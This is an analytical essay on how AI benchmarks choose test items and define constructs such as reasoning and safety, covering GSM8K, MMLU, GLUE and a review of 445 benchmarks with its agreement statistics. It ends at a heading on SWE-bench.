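# Convenience sampling and contested construct definitions in AI benchmark design

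## What does a benchmark score claim to measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use the score, usually the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, to compare AI systems and track progress over time. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or teach children. They care about its score on a particular set of problems only as evidence of that ability. Kearns adds that AI researchers nonetheless mostly report benchmark results as if the result and the ability were the same thing.

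A benchmark score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure for two reasons. First, a benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand of the vast number of questions that could test that ability, and designers often choose the ones that are easiest to get. Second, researchers may use the word for the ability, such as "reasoning" or "safety", to mean different things.

### The parts of a benchmark

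GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a convenient example because it is simple and very widely used. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced this set of about 8,500 word problems, with a little over a thousand for testing models and the rest for training them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a typical problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72. Solutions take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them independently, and the team fixed or discarded any problem on which the two answers differed.

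Each problem is an *item*, one question that counts separately towards the score. The *scoring rule* gives credit when the model's final number matches the reference answer, and the *score* is the share of test items with a match. The *construct* is the capability or property that the benchmark's designers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Some papers call it the "phenomenon" or "concept". For GSM8K, it is something like multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Operationalisation* is the choice of these items and this scoring rule to measure the construct. The *claim* is whatever somebody asserts based on the score, such as "this model reasons well".

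Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct final answer by flawed reasoning. The scoring rule gives those solutions full marks, so a claim about reasoning based on the score relies on steps that nobody checked.

### Two inferences

If a model gets 95% on GSM8K and its makers conclude that it reasons well, they have made two inferences. They first infer from its score on the thousand or so test items how well it would do on all the grade-school word problems that might have been in the test. They then infer from its success on grade-school word problems that it reasons well. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what benchmark results can support, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call the first inference *generalization* and the second *conceptualization*. They add a third between the two, extrapolation from one benchmark to other benchmarks for the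 same task, but grant that researchers can often treat extrapolation and conceptualization as a single step.

They also borrow a comparison from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who likened such inferences to the spans of a bridge, which nobody can cross if one span fails. Convenience sampling, or choosing items because they are readily available, weakens generalization because those items may be unlike the rest. A contested definition, where competent researchers define the construct in incompatible ways, weakens conceptualization. GSM8K has had both problems, and they are separable.

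### From the chosen items to all such items

The *item population* is all the items that designers could have used to test the construct. For GSM8K, that would be every word problem solvable in a few steps of basic arithmetic, which is too many to list. A *sampling frame* is a list of items, or a generator of them, to draw from. Cobbe and colleagues had no such frame. Their contractors wrote problems with the help of seed questions from the language model GPT-3, and the team measured how similar the problems were to keep writers from reusing templates.

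Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, later turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each to make 50 parallel tests of 100 items. One model, Gemma2-9B, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst, but scores on 100-item tests vary a good deal by chance, so that spread proves little. The scores on the original 100 problems are stronger evidence, because for 21 of the 25 models they were on the high side of the range of scores on the generated tests. The generator is a narrow sampling frame, since every problem it produces is a variation on one of the original 100.

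*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives examples of several ways to choose items. Reusing questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, is *convenience sampling*. In *targeted sampling*, designers define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items within it. One team did this by compiling news sources with differing opinions to test how well models could synthesise them. In *criterion sampling*, designers keep every item in a larger set that meets stated rules; another team filtered recent machine learning articles to produce questions for literature reviews. In *probability sampling*, designers select items at random, and each item has a known, non-zero probability of selection. That probability is the same for every item in simple random sampling, the most basic form. A benchmark on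 rewriting informal text as academic prose comes close to this, since it used a random selection of passages from the research search engine Semantic Scholar.

Of these, targeted sampling is the closest match for GSM8K, because contractors wrote its items to a specification of difficulty, arithmetic and variety. The fit is imperfect because the items did not exist until the contractors wrote them.

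The AIME is a clear example of why the choice matters. Candidates take it without calculators, so the people who set it choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues observe that a model's score on such questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models have struggled with. The questions are good and experts wrote them, but the no-calculator rule, which has nothing to do with AI, makes them unrepresentative.

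Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough for generalization: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The first condition usually fails through *contamination*, when test items or close copies get into a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested GSM8K for contamination by commissioning 1,205 new problems in the same style, which they called GSM1k. To check how well the two sets matched, they showed people one new problem among four old ones. People picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems, compared with 4.07 old ones.

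The worst-affected models did 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K items word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation, though the moderate correlation leaves much of the gap unexplained. The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop.

Here some models' scores failed to generalize, even though nobody disagreed about the construct, which was the ability to solve grade-school problems. The old items overstated that ability in these models. The cause was probably contamination more than a poor choice of items. The two are connected in practice, because items taken from an existing exam or dataset may well have appeared in models' training data.

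### From grade-school problems to reasoning

GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, is a model for which generalization holds. Its score fell by a negligible amount when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in the test questions, which raises the question of whether it could reason.

The two teams that tested GSM8K that year disagreed about whether current models could reason. Zhang and colleagues thought that even the models with inflated scores could, because they solved problems they could not have seen. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still got over half of the new problems right. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, a definition meant to exclude imitating steps seen in training. They suspected that current models were imitating such steps. When they added to each problem a clause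 that looked relevant but wasn't, scores fell by as much as 65%.

The disagreement is partly about the evidence, which differed, but much of it is about what "reasoning" means. On one view, solving unseen problems of a familiar type is reasoning, at least of an elementary sort. On the other, it might be skilled pattern-matching, and no number of further correct answers of that type would show whether a model is reasoning. The scores come from 2024 models and have little to do with current ones, but higher scores would not resolve the disagreement over the word.

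In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues roughly extrapolated from their results that a model trained on GSM8K's training problems would need about 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to solve 80% of the test. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, several million times fewer, trained on machine-written problems of the same type. That is a real achievement at grade-school maths, but it would be a poor basis for saying that the model reasons well in general. A reader who saw only the score could not tell this model from a far broader system with the same score.

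### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account of the idea, after a committee of the American Psychological Association found that existing notions of validity did not cover personality tests.

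Sometimes, they wrote, a tester can define a universe of items and sample systematically from it. A spelling test is roughly like that. In other cases, the tester can check scores against an outside criterion, such as later job performance. Construct validity becomes the issue when nobody accepts any universe of items or any criterion as an adequate definition of the quality being measured. The tester then has to assemble indirect evidence.

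They illustrated this with an imaginary test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. A sceptic could suggest that the test actually measures academic ambition, but the scores have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes that explanation hard to defend.

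Researchers now sort such evidence into kinds, of which four matter most for benchmarks.

- *Content validity* concerns whether the items cover the construct. GSM8K covers grade-school arithmetic well; as a test of reasoning at large it lacks, among much else, proofs and legal argument.
- *Convergent validity* is agreement between tests of the same construct. Models that do well on GSM8K should do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning.
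- *Discriminant validity* requires that the scores agree less with tests of other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which many of the students' errors turn out to come from misreading the question, so that a low score no longer means what it seemed to. GSM8K is open to the same worry, since Cobbe and colleagues located its difficulty both in interpreting the question and in reasoning through the steps.
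- *Predictive validity* is success in forecasting performance elsewhere. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the case of someone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, and who ought to check that the one goes with the other.

Showing that a test measures a construct requires some agreement on what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that tie it to other constructs and to things one can observe. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

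Later theorists have disputed this account. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct really exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this requirement too strict for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and he prefers the network account. He accepts that researchers with different networks for "reasoning" therefore have different conceptions of it.

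### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) used these ideas to criticize the most prestigious AI benchmarks. They argued that benchmarks of "general" ability resemble the museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired the paper's title. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world, but the monster Grover finds a hodgepodge of rooms and then a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

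Raji and colleagues used GLUE, a collection of tasks for "general language understanding", as one of their two main cases. GLUE's creators began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues likened the results of such choices to "samples of convenience". They would have expected some theory of the ability in question to guide the selection.

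Better selection could fix that fault, but Raji and colleagues also argue that no selection would be good enough, because every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. Finiteness alone doesn't establish this, since a poll of a few thousand voters can represent millions if the pollster knows who counts as a voter and samples them at random. But "general language understanding" has no agreed population of items to sample from, which is exactly where Cronbach and Meehl thought sampling from a universe of items failed. Put this way, the argument seems right, and it doesn't rule out narrower benchmarks. Raji and colleagues themselves wanted benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks.

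Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as a worked example and judged it generally valid for grade-school maths questions. They noted, however, that contamination had probably raised scores over time, and that arithmetic mistakes could lower the score of a model that had reasoned correctly. They were less comfortable with treating scores as a measure of logical reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the dataset already moves within a few lines from grade-school word problems to human performance in "complex logical domains". Bean and colleagues suggest rating every problem for how much reading comprehension and how much logical reasoning it demands, so that a reader could see which of the two a model was failing at.

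## How common are convenience samples and contested definitions?

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and recorded how designers had chosen items and defined constructs. By their count, 39.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples, and 47.8% of the definitions that designers gave were contested. These are the best figures available, but they are rough, because two reviewers reading the same paper often disagreed about how the designers had chosen the items, and even about whether the paper defined the construct.

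### How the review worked

The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search left 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Many of these only reported scores on other people's benchmarks, so the team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen the titles and abstracts. This screening removed 1,251 papers that did not seem to create a benchmark, 92 that needed audio, video or other material beyond text and images, and 324 whose main contribution was something else. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522, each in their own area, and kept 445.

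The screening could miss relevant papers, but irrelevant ones could not reach the final set because the experts checked everything that passed. To estimate the loss, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. They would have kept nine, of which the model had kept eight. Because nine is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant papers that the model kept is wide, running from about 52% to almost 100%. Lost papers would distort the percentages only if their methods of choosing items or defining constructs differed from those in the other papers, which is possible but not obviously the case.

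For each benchmark, one expert filled in a questionnaire about the construct, the items, the scoring rule and the authors' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the sorting. So the results for most papers depend on one person's reading. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their rate of agreement is the main evidence of how reliable the figures are.

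### How designers chose their items

Reviewers could record several methods of selection for one benchmark, and they did so for about half of them.

| Method | Used at all | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

"Random" is the review's nearest category to probability sampling.

The mixtures make the 39.3% harder to interpret. A designer who takes an old exam because it is readily available, then drops every question with a diagram, has combined convenience and criterion sampling. Another might draw questions at random from an existing dataset, which would give a fair sample of the dataset, but the dataset might still represent the construct poorly. The 12.3% that used only convenience sampling are the clearest cases of the problem, and a fairly small minority.

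Many people quote a different number, 27%, which comes from Bean and colleagues' own paper. In their results, they report that 12.3% of benchmarks used convenience sampling exclusively and that "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy. In their recommendations, they write that 27.0% used convenience sampling and leave out the 12.3%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, repeats the 27% figure. The Decoder's news report, *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*, gives the full total of about 39%.

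The other percentages also support the higher total for convenience sampling, 39.3% rather than 27.0%. According to the table, 47.6% of benchmarks used a single method. If the other 52.4% used at least two each, the figures in the "used at all" column must add up to at least 152.4%. They add up to 157.8% if convenience sampling is 39.3%, but only 145.5% if it is 27.0%. The lower sum is possible only if reviewers recorded no method for several per cent of the benchmarks.

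The review also recorded where items came from. Designers wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of benchmarks, took items from existing benchmarks for 42.6%, used human exams or other existing sources for 38.2%, and generated items with language models for 31.2%. Only a third relied on a single source, and 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark.

The text is inconsistent here too. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues say that 38.2% of benchmarks reused earlier benchmarks or exams, which cannot be right if 42.6% reused earlier benchmarks alone. They also write that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size, well above the 31.2% with items generated by language models. These two figures could be compatible if "synthetic" includes items made by simple programs, but Bean and colleagues do not say whether it does. Reusing old material is clearly common, whichever reuse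 figure is right. It is not quite the same as convenience sampling, though, since a designer can have good reasons for picking a particular old dataset.

### How many definitions are contested

Reviewers found that 348 papers (78.2%) explicitly defined the construct. They judged 52.2% of these definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, though the contested category also included constructs with no clear definition. One benchmark in the agreed group tested how well models' output matched established psychological categories. An example of a contested construct was "harmlessness", which AI alignment benchmarks often target.

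Of all 445 benchmarks, about 37% gave a contested definition, 41% gave a widely agreed one and 22% gave none. Bean and colleagues write at one point that 47.8% of benchmarks had no consensus definition, but that figure applies only to benchmarks that gave a definition.

Their appendix gives different numbers again, listing 225 benchmarks as contested, 203 as widely agreed and 27 as not defined. By this count, contested constructs outnumber widely agreed ones, while the main text reports the reverse. The figure of 27 also seems inconsistent with the same appendix's count of 99 papers that gave no definition.

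The two sets of figures probably measure different things. The questionnaire asked whether the *construct* had a widely agreed definition, and a reviewer could answer that even for a paper that never defined it. If the 47.8% covers only the 348 papers with definitions, about 166 of those were contested. The other 59 or so contested cases would be benchmarks that left the construct undefined even though, in the reviewer's opinion, people define it in incompatible ways. On this reading, about half of all the benchmarks had a contested construct, and the 47.8% leaves out some of the worst cases. This does not explain why the appendix counts add up to 455 when the review covered 445 benchmarks. Most of the appendix totals are slightly too high, but not by enough to change any percentage much.

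Bean and colleagues had posted no revised version of their preprint by February 2026, so none of these discrepancies had been corrected there.

On the review's project page, Bean and colleagues write that roughly half of benchmarks lack definitions that are both clear and uncontested. Other public summaries are less accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), says that around half of the benchmarks measured abstract ideas without clearly defining them. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues also wrote that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. The review does not show this, because a definition can be both clear and contested. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues stated plainly what they meant by logical reasoning, but other competent researchers mean something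 else by it.

### How far the reviewers agreed

All these percentages depend on reviewers' ability to tell a convenience sample from a targeted one, or a contested definition from an agreed one. Judging by the papers that two people read, reviewers often could not make these distinctions.

| What the reviewers judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the authors' claims fit their definition | 92.7% | 0.854 |
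| Where the items came from | 54.2% | 0.561 |
| Whether the definition was contested | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| How the authors selected items | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| Whether the authors gave a definition | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| Average over all 30 questions | 68.1% | 0.524 |

The right-hand column is a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

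κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the reviewers agreed no more often than if both had picked answers out of a hat. Whether the authors gave a definition is a yes-or-no question, so k is 2 and guessing would produce 50% agreement. The reviewers managed 53.66%, and (0.5366 − 0.5) / 0.5 is 0.073. That works out at 22 papers out of 41. (The percentages fit 41 papers and not 46, presumably because at least one reviewer thought that the other five did not belong in the review.)

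Even this figure may be too high, because the formula assumes that a guessing reviewer chooses every answer equally often. Bean and colleagues preferred this formula because better-known statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, can be unreliable when nearly all papers get the same answer. But reviewers in the full study answered "yes, there is a definition" 78.2% of the time. Two people who said "yes" at random that often would agree on about 66% of papers, more than the 53.7% the reviewers achieved. With only 41 papers, the gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that two reviewers could reliably recognise the same definition.

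The same goes for contested definitions. A kappa of 0.317 is well above 0.073, but it implies four possible answers, and the appendix lists only three. With three, kappa would be 0.23. If reviewers had assigned those three answers at random, in the proportions listed in the appendix, they would have agreed about 45% of the time, compared with the 48.8% observed.

Disagreement of this kind may give some support to the review's conclusion, because if two experts cannot agree on whether "reasoning" has a settled definition, it probably doesn't have one. But the experts may also have understood the question differently, with one asking whether the paper's wording was clear and the other whether the whole field would accept it.

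Reviewers could tick several sampling methods, so "agreement" on these questions is the average overlap between two reviewers' answers. Overlap is the number of methods that both ticked divided by the number that either ticked. An average of 37.8% therefore doesn't mean that reviewers gave identical answers for 37.8% of papers. To calculate kappa, the team counted any overlap above 0.3 as agreement. The resulting kappa of 0.122 implies that 23 of the 41 pairs of answers were above that threshold.

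This test is lenient. For example, one reviewer might tick convenience and criterion sampling while the other ticks criterion and targeted sampling. They share one of the three methods they ticked between them, an overlap of 0.33, so they count as agreeing even though they disagree about whether the benchmark used a convenience sample. Two people who each ticked two of the four methods at random would pass five times out of six. In the 18 pairs that failed, the reviewers' choices barely overlapped.

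Reviewers could easily disagree about how to classify the sampling in SQuAD, a well-known reading-comprehension benchmark. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, describe how crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles for it. A reviewer might call this targeted sampling because people wrote the questions for the purpose, or convenience sampling because Wikipedia is free and always available. The review's categories do not settle such cases, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the low agreement on sampling suggests they could improve their definitions.

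These labels are a poor guide to any particular benchmark, but the overall percentages could still be roughly right because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. If reviewers mislabeled one in five papers that used convenience samples and one in five that did not, a true share of 32% would show up as 39%. Mistakes might also run mostly one way. Authors seldom say that they used whatever was available, so reviewers may have missed convenience samples more often than they wrongly reported them, in which case the true share would be higher than the reported one. It seems safe to say that convenience sampling is common in published benchmarks and that most designers do not select items at random. The data are not precise enough to show whether the share with convenience samples is nearer a quarter or a half, so the decimal places mean very little.

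### Do benchmark authors claim too much?

Bean and colleagues, who ask on their project page whether there is "a scientific crisis in AI evaluations", report one result that makes the situation look less dire. Reviewers judged that the claims in a paper stayed within the scope of its own definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in 18. Most benchmark designers, it seems, do not define a narrow skill and then claim to have measured a broader one.

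Reviewers agreed on this question 92.7% of the time, but two reviewers who each said "yes" at random 96% of the time would agree about as often. The wrong 18 papers may therefore have been identified as exceptions. Still, with agreement this high and "yes" so dominant, both reviewers must have said "yes" to the great majority of papers, so the general finding that reviewers saw few overclaims is probably sound.

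This is only modestly reassuring. An author can define reasoning as solving a certain type of puzzle, claim only that models can or cannot solve such puzzles, and pass this test, however eccentric the definition and whichever puzzles they chose. Ten papers could define "reasoning" in ten ways and all pass. The question also did not cover what happens after publication, when a company announces the score without the definition.

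It is also encouraging that just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and that 35.2% compared results with other benchmarks for similar constructs. Bean and colleagues think the problems are fixable, but point out that the job has become much harder. A decade ago researchers tested whether a system could recognise handwritten digits, where a right answer is easy to define. Now they want to measure reasoning and harmlessness, but do not yet have adequate methods.

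### Benchmarks outside the review

Bean and colleagues searched six academic conferences, which are a convenient but incomplete source of benchmarks. They note that they probably missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist journals, such as medical ones. Industry researchers wrote 33 of the reviewed papers on their own and another 186 with academics, but some of the tests that companies use to promote or vet their models never go through a conference. The review also counts each benchmark once, regardless of how widely it is used.

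The larger problem now is that the period covered by Bean and colleagues ends in 2024. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models between January 2022 and August 2026, and about three quarters of them appeared after 2024. The tests have also changed. The share aimed at agents, systems that use tools or act in some environment, rose from 9.0% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.3% in the same months of 2026. Choosing items for such a test may involve picking websites or writing a simulator, which is very different from reusing an exam.

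Wang also recorded where the test material came from. In the 2026 papers, 79.0% used material that people had written or recorded, 51.3% used material from generative models, and 32.7% used programs or simulations. The share using model-generated material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024, then levelled off. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, assigned these labels. Wang checked 100 sampled papers by hand and found that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how accurate the labels were. The mapping has no category for convenience sampling, so it cannot show whether the practice has become more or less common since 2024.

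"Safety" is among the terms that researchers define most variously. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In the wider review, a similar share of benchmarks (41%) gave a widely agreed definition. The similarity may be a coincidence, because an established framework can still be contested, but neither count suggests that most designers start from shared definitions. Yu and colleagues also found that 170 of the safety benchmarks tested only for risks that the designers had specified in advance. They ask readers to treat their counts as indicative rather than precise, and the wider review's counts call for the same caution.

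*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. The researchers, from the European Commission, started with well-cited critiques and followed citations in both directions, generally leaving out papers that only proposed a new benchmark. The review shows what critics object to, including unclear constructs and poorly documented data, and that scholars in many disciplines share these worries. It is sometimes cited alongside Bean and colleagues as if it confirmed their numbers, but it cannot be used to estimate how many benchmarks have any given fault, because it does not examine a random or complete set of them.

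Kraft and colleagues provide a more useful independent count of actual practice, though they covered only 30 question-answering benchmarks. They chose the 20 most cited benchmarks with active leaderboards, plus the ten others that appeared most often in reports on leading models, so their results better reflect the tests people use. People had written the items for 20 of the 30 benchmarks, and 13 drew on web sources, often Wikipedia. The two readers of each paper reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on yes-or-no questions. That figure is not directly comparable with the ones above, but it fits a pattern in the larger review, where reviewers agreed much more about where items came from than about what kind of sample they were.

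Kraft and colleagues looked for signs that designers had thought about whom their questions represented, though they did not classify sampling methods either. They found that 29 of the 30 benchmarks were only in English and that just one paper described any steps to deal with social representation.

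## Why do benchmark designers use convenience samples?

Drawing items at random requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of all reasoning problems. A designer who wants to test "reasoning" or "knowledge" has to find or write the items, and the easiest to find are those somebody has already written for another purpose.

### No list to draw from

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, an economic analysis of how benchmarks get made, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat a benchmark as a sample from all the questions one could ask in a domain, ranked by how hard experts find them. They observe that designers pick questions that span a range of difficulty and have a clear, verifiable answer, rather than sampling at random. Random sampling seems infeasible, since the full distribution of questions exists only in theory.

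Even without a list, designers can divide a domain into parts and commission items for each part instead of using whatever is available, much as GSM8K's designers did for grade-school arithmetic. Lists also exist for some kinds of work. GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their code, has a dated record of every change anyone has proposed to a public project. So the missing list is a good explanation of why random sampling is rare, but a weaker one of why convenience sampling is common. Costs and incentives probably explain more of that.

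### Experts are expensive

Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, trace the preference for available material to machine learning's turn towards very large datasets around 2009. Researchers at the time dismissed skilled human annotation as "slow and expensive to acquire" and instead collected data from the web and had non-expert crowdworkers label it. Paullada and colleagues repeat one data scientist's description of the result as "if it is available to us, we ingest it". They are describing datasets in general, many of which are used for both training and testing. Quantity is more useful in training than in testing, so the habit of using whatever is available may have spread to tests from training data, where it made more sense.

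Esposito and Zhang report recent pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35 to 50% more, while people doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. The hardest quarter of tasks paid about 28 percentage points more than the easiest quarter, after adjusting for domain, credentials and experience. These results suggest that the difficulty of a benchmark item raises its cost, but they can't be used to calculate that cost because they are premiums over other pay, and they mix evaluation work with training work.

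Counting hours of expert attention may be more informative. To make a cleaner version of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark described below, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 items and kept 500. That is 5,097 reviews, or about ten for each item kept, not including the work of creating the items, which already existed.

Whoever pays for this work also gives most of its value away, because anyone can use a published benchmark for free. Esposito and Zhang put this into a simple model. Suppose that a benchmark's maker captures a share α of the benefit that its validity brings to society, where α is less than 1. The maker keeps improving the benchmark only until

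α × (social benefit of the next dollar spent) = one dollar.

If α is one fifth, the maker stops spending when another dollar would still produce five dollars of benefit. This follows directly from the assumption about α, whose size Esposito and Zhang don't estimate. The assumption is reasonable for an academic team, but less clearly so for an AI company, which might gain a lot from a benchmark that makes its models look good. Esposito and Zhang think companies have an incentive to produce too many such benchmarks.

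### Computers can only mark some answers

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark, explains that it uses multiple-choice questions because free-form writing is "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a similar reason for choosing programming in *SWE-bench*. They wanted tasks that were hard for models but whose solutions were easy to check, and programmers already write automated tests for their code.

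Exams and well-tested code are obvious sources for a designer who needs an answer key, and work that has no answer key tends to be left out. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) describe their earlier comparison of what clinicians wanted AI to do with the clinical benchmarks that existed. Some of the most urgent requests, such as help with documentation and administrative work, had no benchmarks. The difficulty of scoring is probably not the only reason, since hospital records are also private, but a set of patient notes is much harder to mark than a multiple-choice question about a thyroid operation.

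### Comparability and credit

The best evidence on incentives comes from *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024), which is based on interviews with 19 people in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in products (including a nurse and a venture capitalist) and three in policy. The team approached people with relevant expertise, asked them to recommend others, posted invitations on LinkedIn and X, and contacted experts through professional networks. All 19 were in the United States and 16 were men. This is also largely a convenience sample, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that it may not represent benchmark users. The interviews can therefore show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

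Several interviewees described pressure to use the same benchmarks as everyone else. A PhD student valued shared benchmarks because "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". The leader of an AI team said that an academic paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark. Another student said that people run MMLU and a few similar tests "because everyone uses them". Consistent with this, Ott and colleagues found that among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The exact figure is uncertain because they estimated that their source, the website Papers With Code, had only about a third of the record-setting results it should have.

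Designers who build a new benchmark have similar reasons to reuse old items as researchers have to run an old benchmark, because items from a familiar dataset come with earlier scores and a reputation. Even MMLU, a mostly new benchmark, includes moral questions from ETHICS, a dataset by many of the same researchers.

Interviewees also complained that benchmark work earns little credit. One PhD student said that a paper presenting a new benchmark will "more likely than not" be rejected because it doesn't offer a new method, so there is "no ROI on that for a PhD student". An industry research scientist said that colleagues underestimate the work: "just come up with the data set. How hard can it be?"

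Leading conferences reject most papers of every kind, and six of them published the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, so the complaint about rejection is weaker than it sounds. The number of new tests has since grown very quickly, as Wang's count of nearly 15,000 papers shows, so a lack of credit can't be stopping many people from making benchmarks. It could still affect how people make them. If a carefully sampled benchmark brings its designers no more credit than a quick one, they have little reason to work on it for an extra year. Adoption is also uncertain. Ott and colleagues found that only half of the language benchmarks in their data had results from three or more different dates. But the interviewees were complaining about benchmark work in general, so the link between low credit and convenience sampling is an inference.

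### How students assembled MMLU

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them by hand from free online sources. They took practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination and for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for admissions. They also took questions from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

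Hendrycks and colleagues give only a loose rule for choosing subjects: they wanted areas that are "important for some people to learn". The closest they come to explaining why there are 57 subjects is pointing out, presumably as a joke, that a well-known test of game-playing AI has 57 Atari games. The supply of free questions clearly mattered, because they grouped the subjects into humanities, social sciences, STEM and an "Other" category for subjects that didn't fit elsewhere or lacked thousands of free questions.

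The result has an American slant. US history and US foreign policy each have their own subject, and no other country has one. The professional medicine questions come from practice material for the American licensing exam, and the high-school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. The selection is roughly what a student in California or Chicago would find by searching for free test questions in English, and nobody seems to have chosen its American emphasis deliberately.

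The availability of free questions may also have affected how much each subject counts. The overall score weights subjects by their number of questions, so a subject with many free questions can count for more than one with the minimum of 100.

One advantage of the exams was that people had already taken them. Hendrycks and colleagues could report that a test-taker at the 95th percentile gets about 87% on the medical exam. They estimated overall expert performance at 89.8% from similar figures, guessing where they had none. A team that wrote new questions would have had to pay experts to take the test.

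MMLU deliberately covers a range of subjects and uses convenient questions within each one. This is a sensible way to find out which exams a model can pass. But Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the test measures "arbitrary real-world *text* understanding". Free practice questions are a poor sample of that, since most of what people read outside school isn't multiple choice.

### How SWE-bench filtered its items

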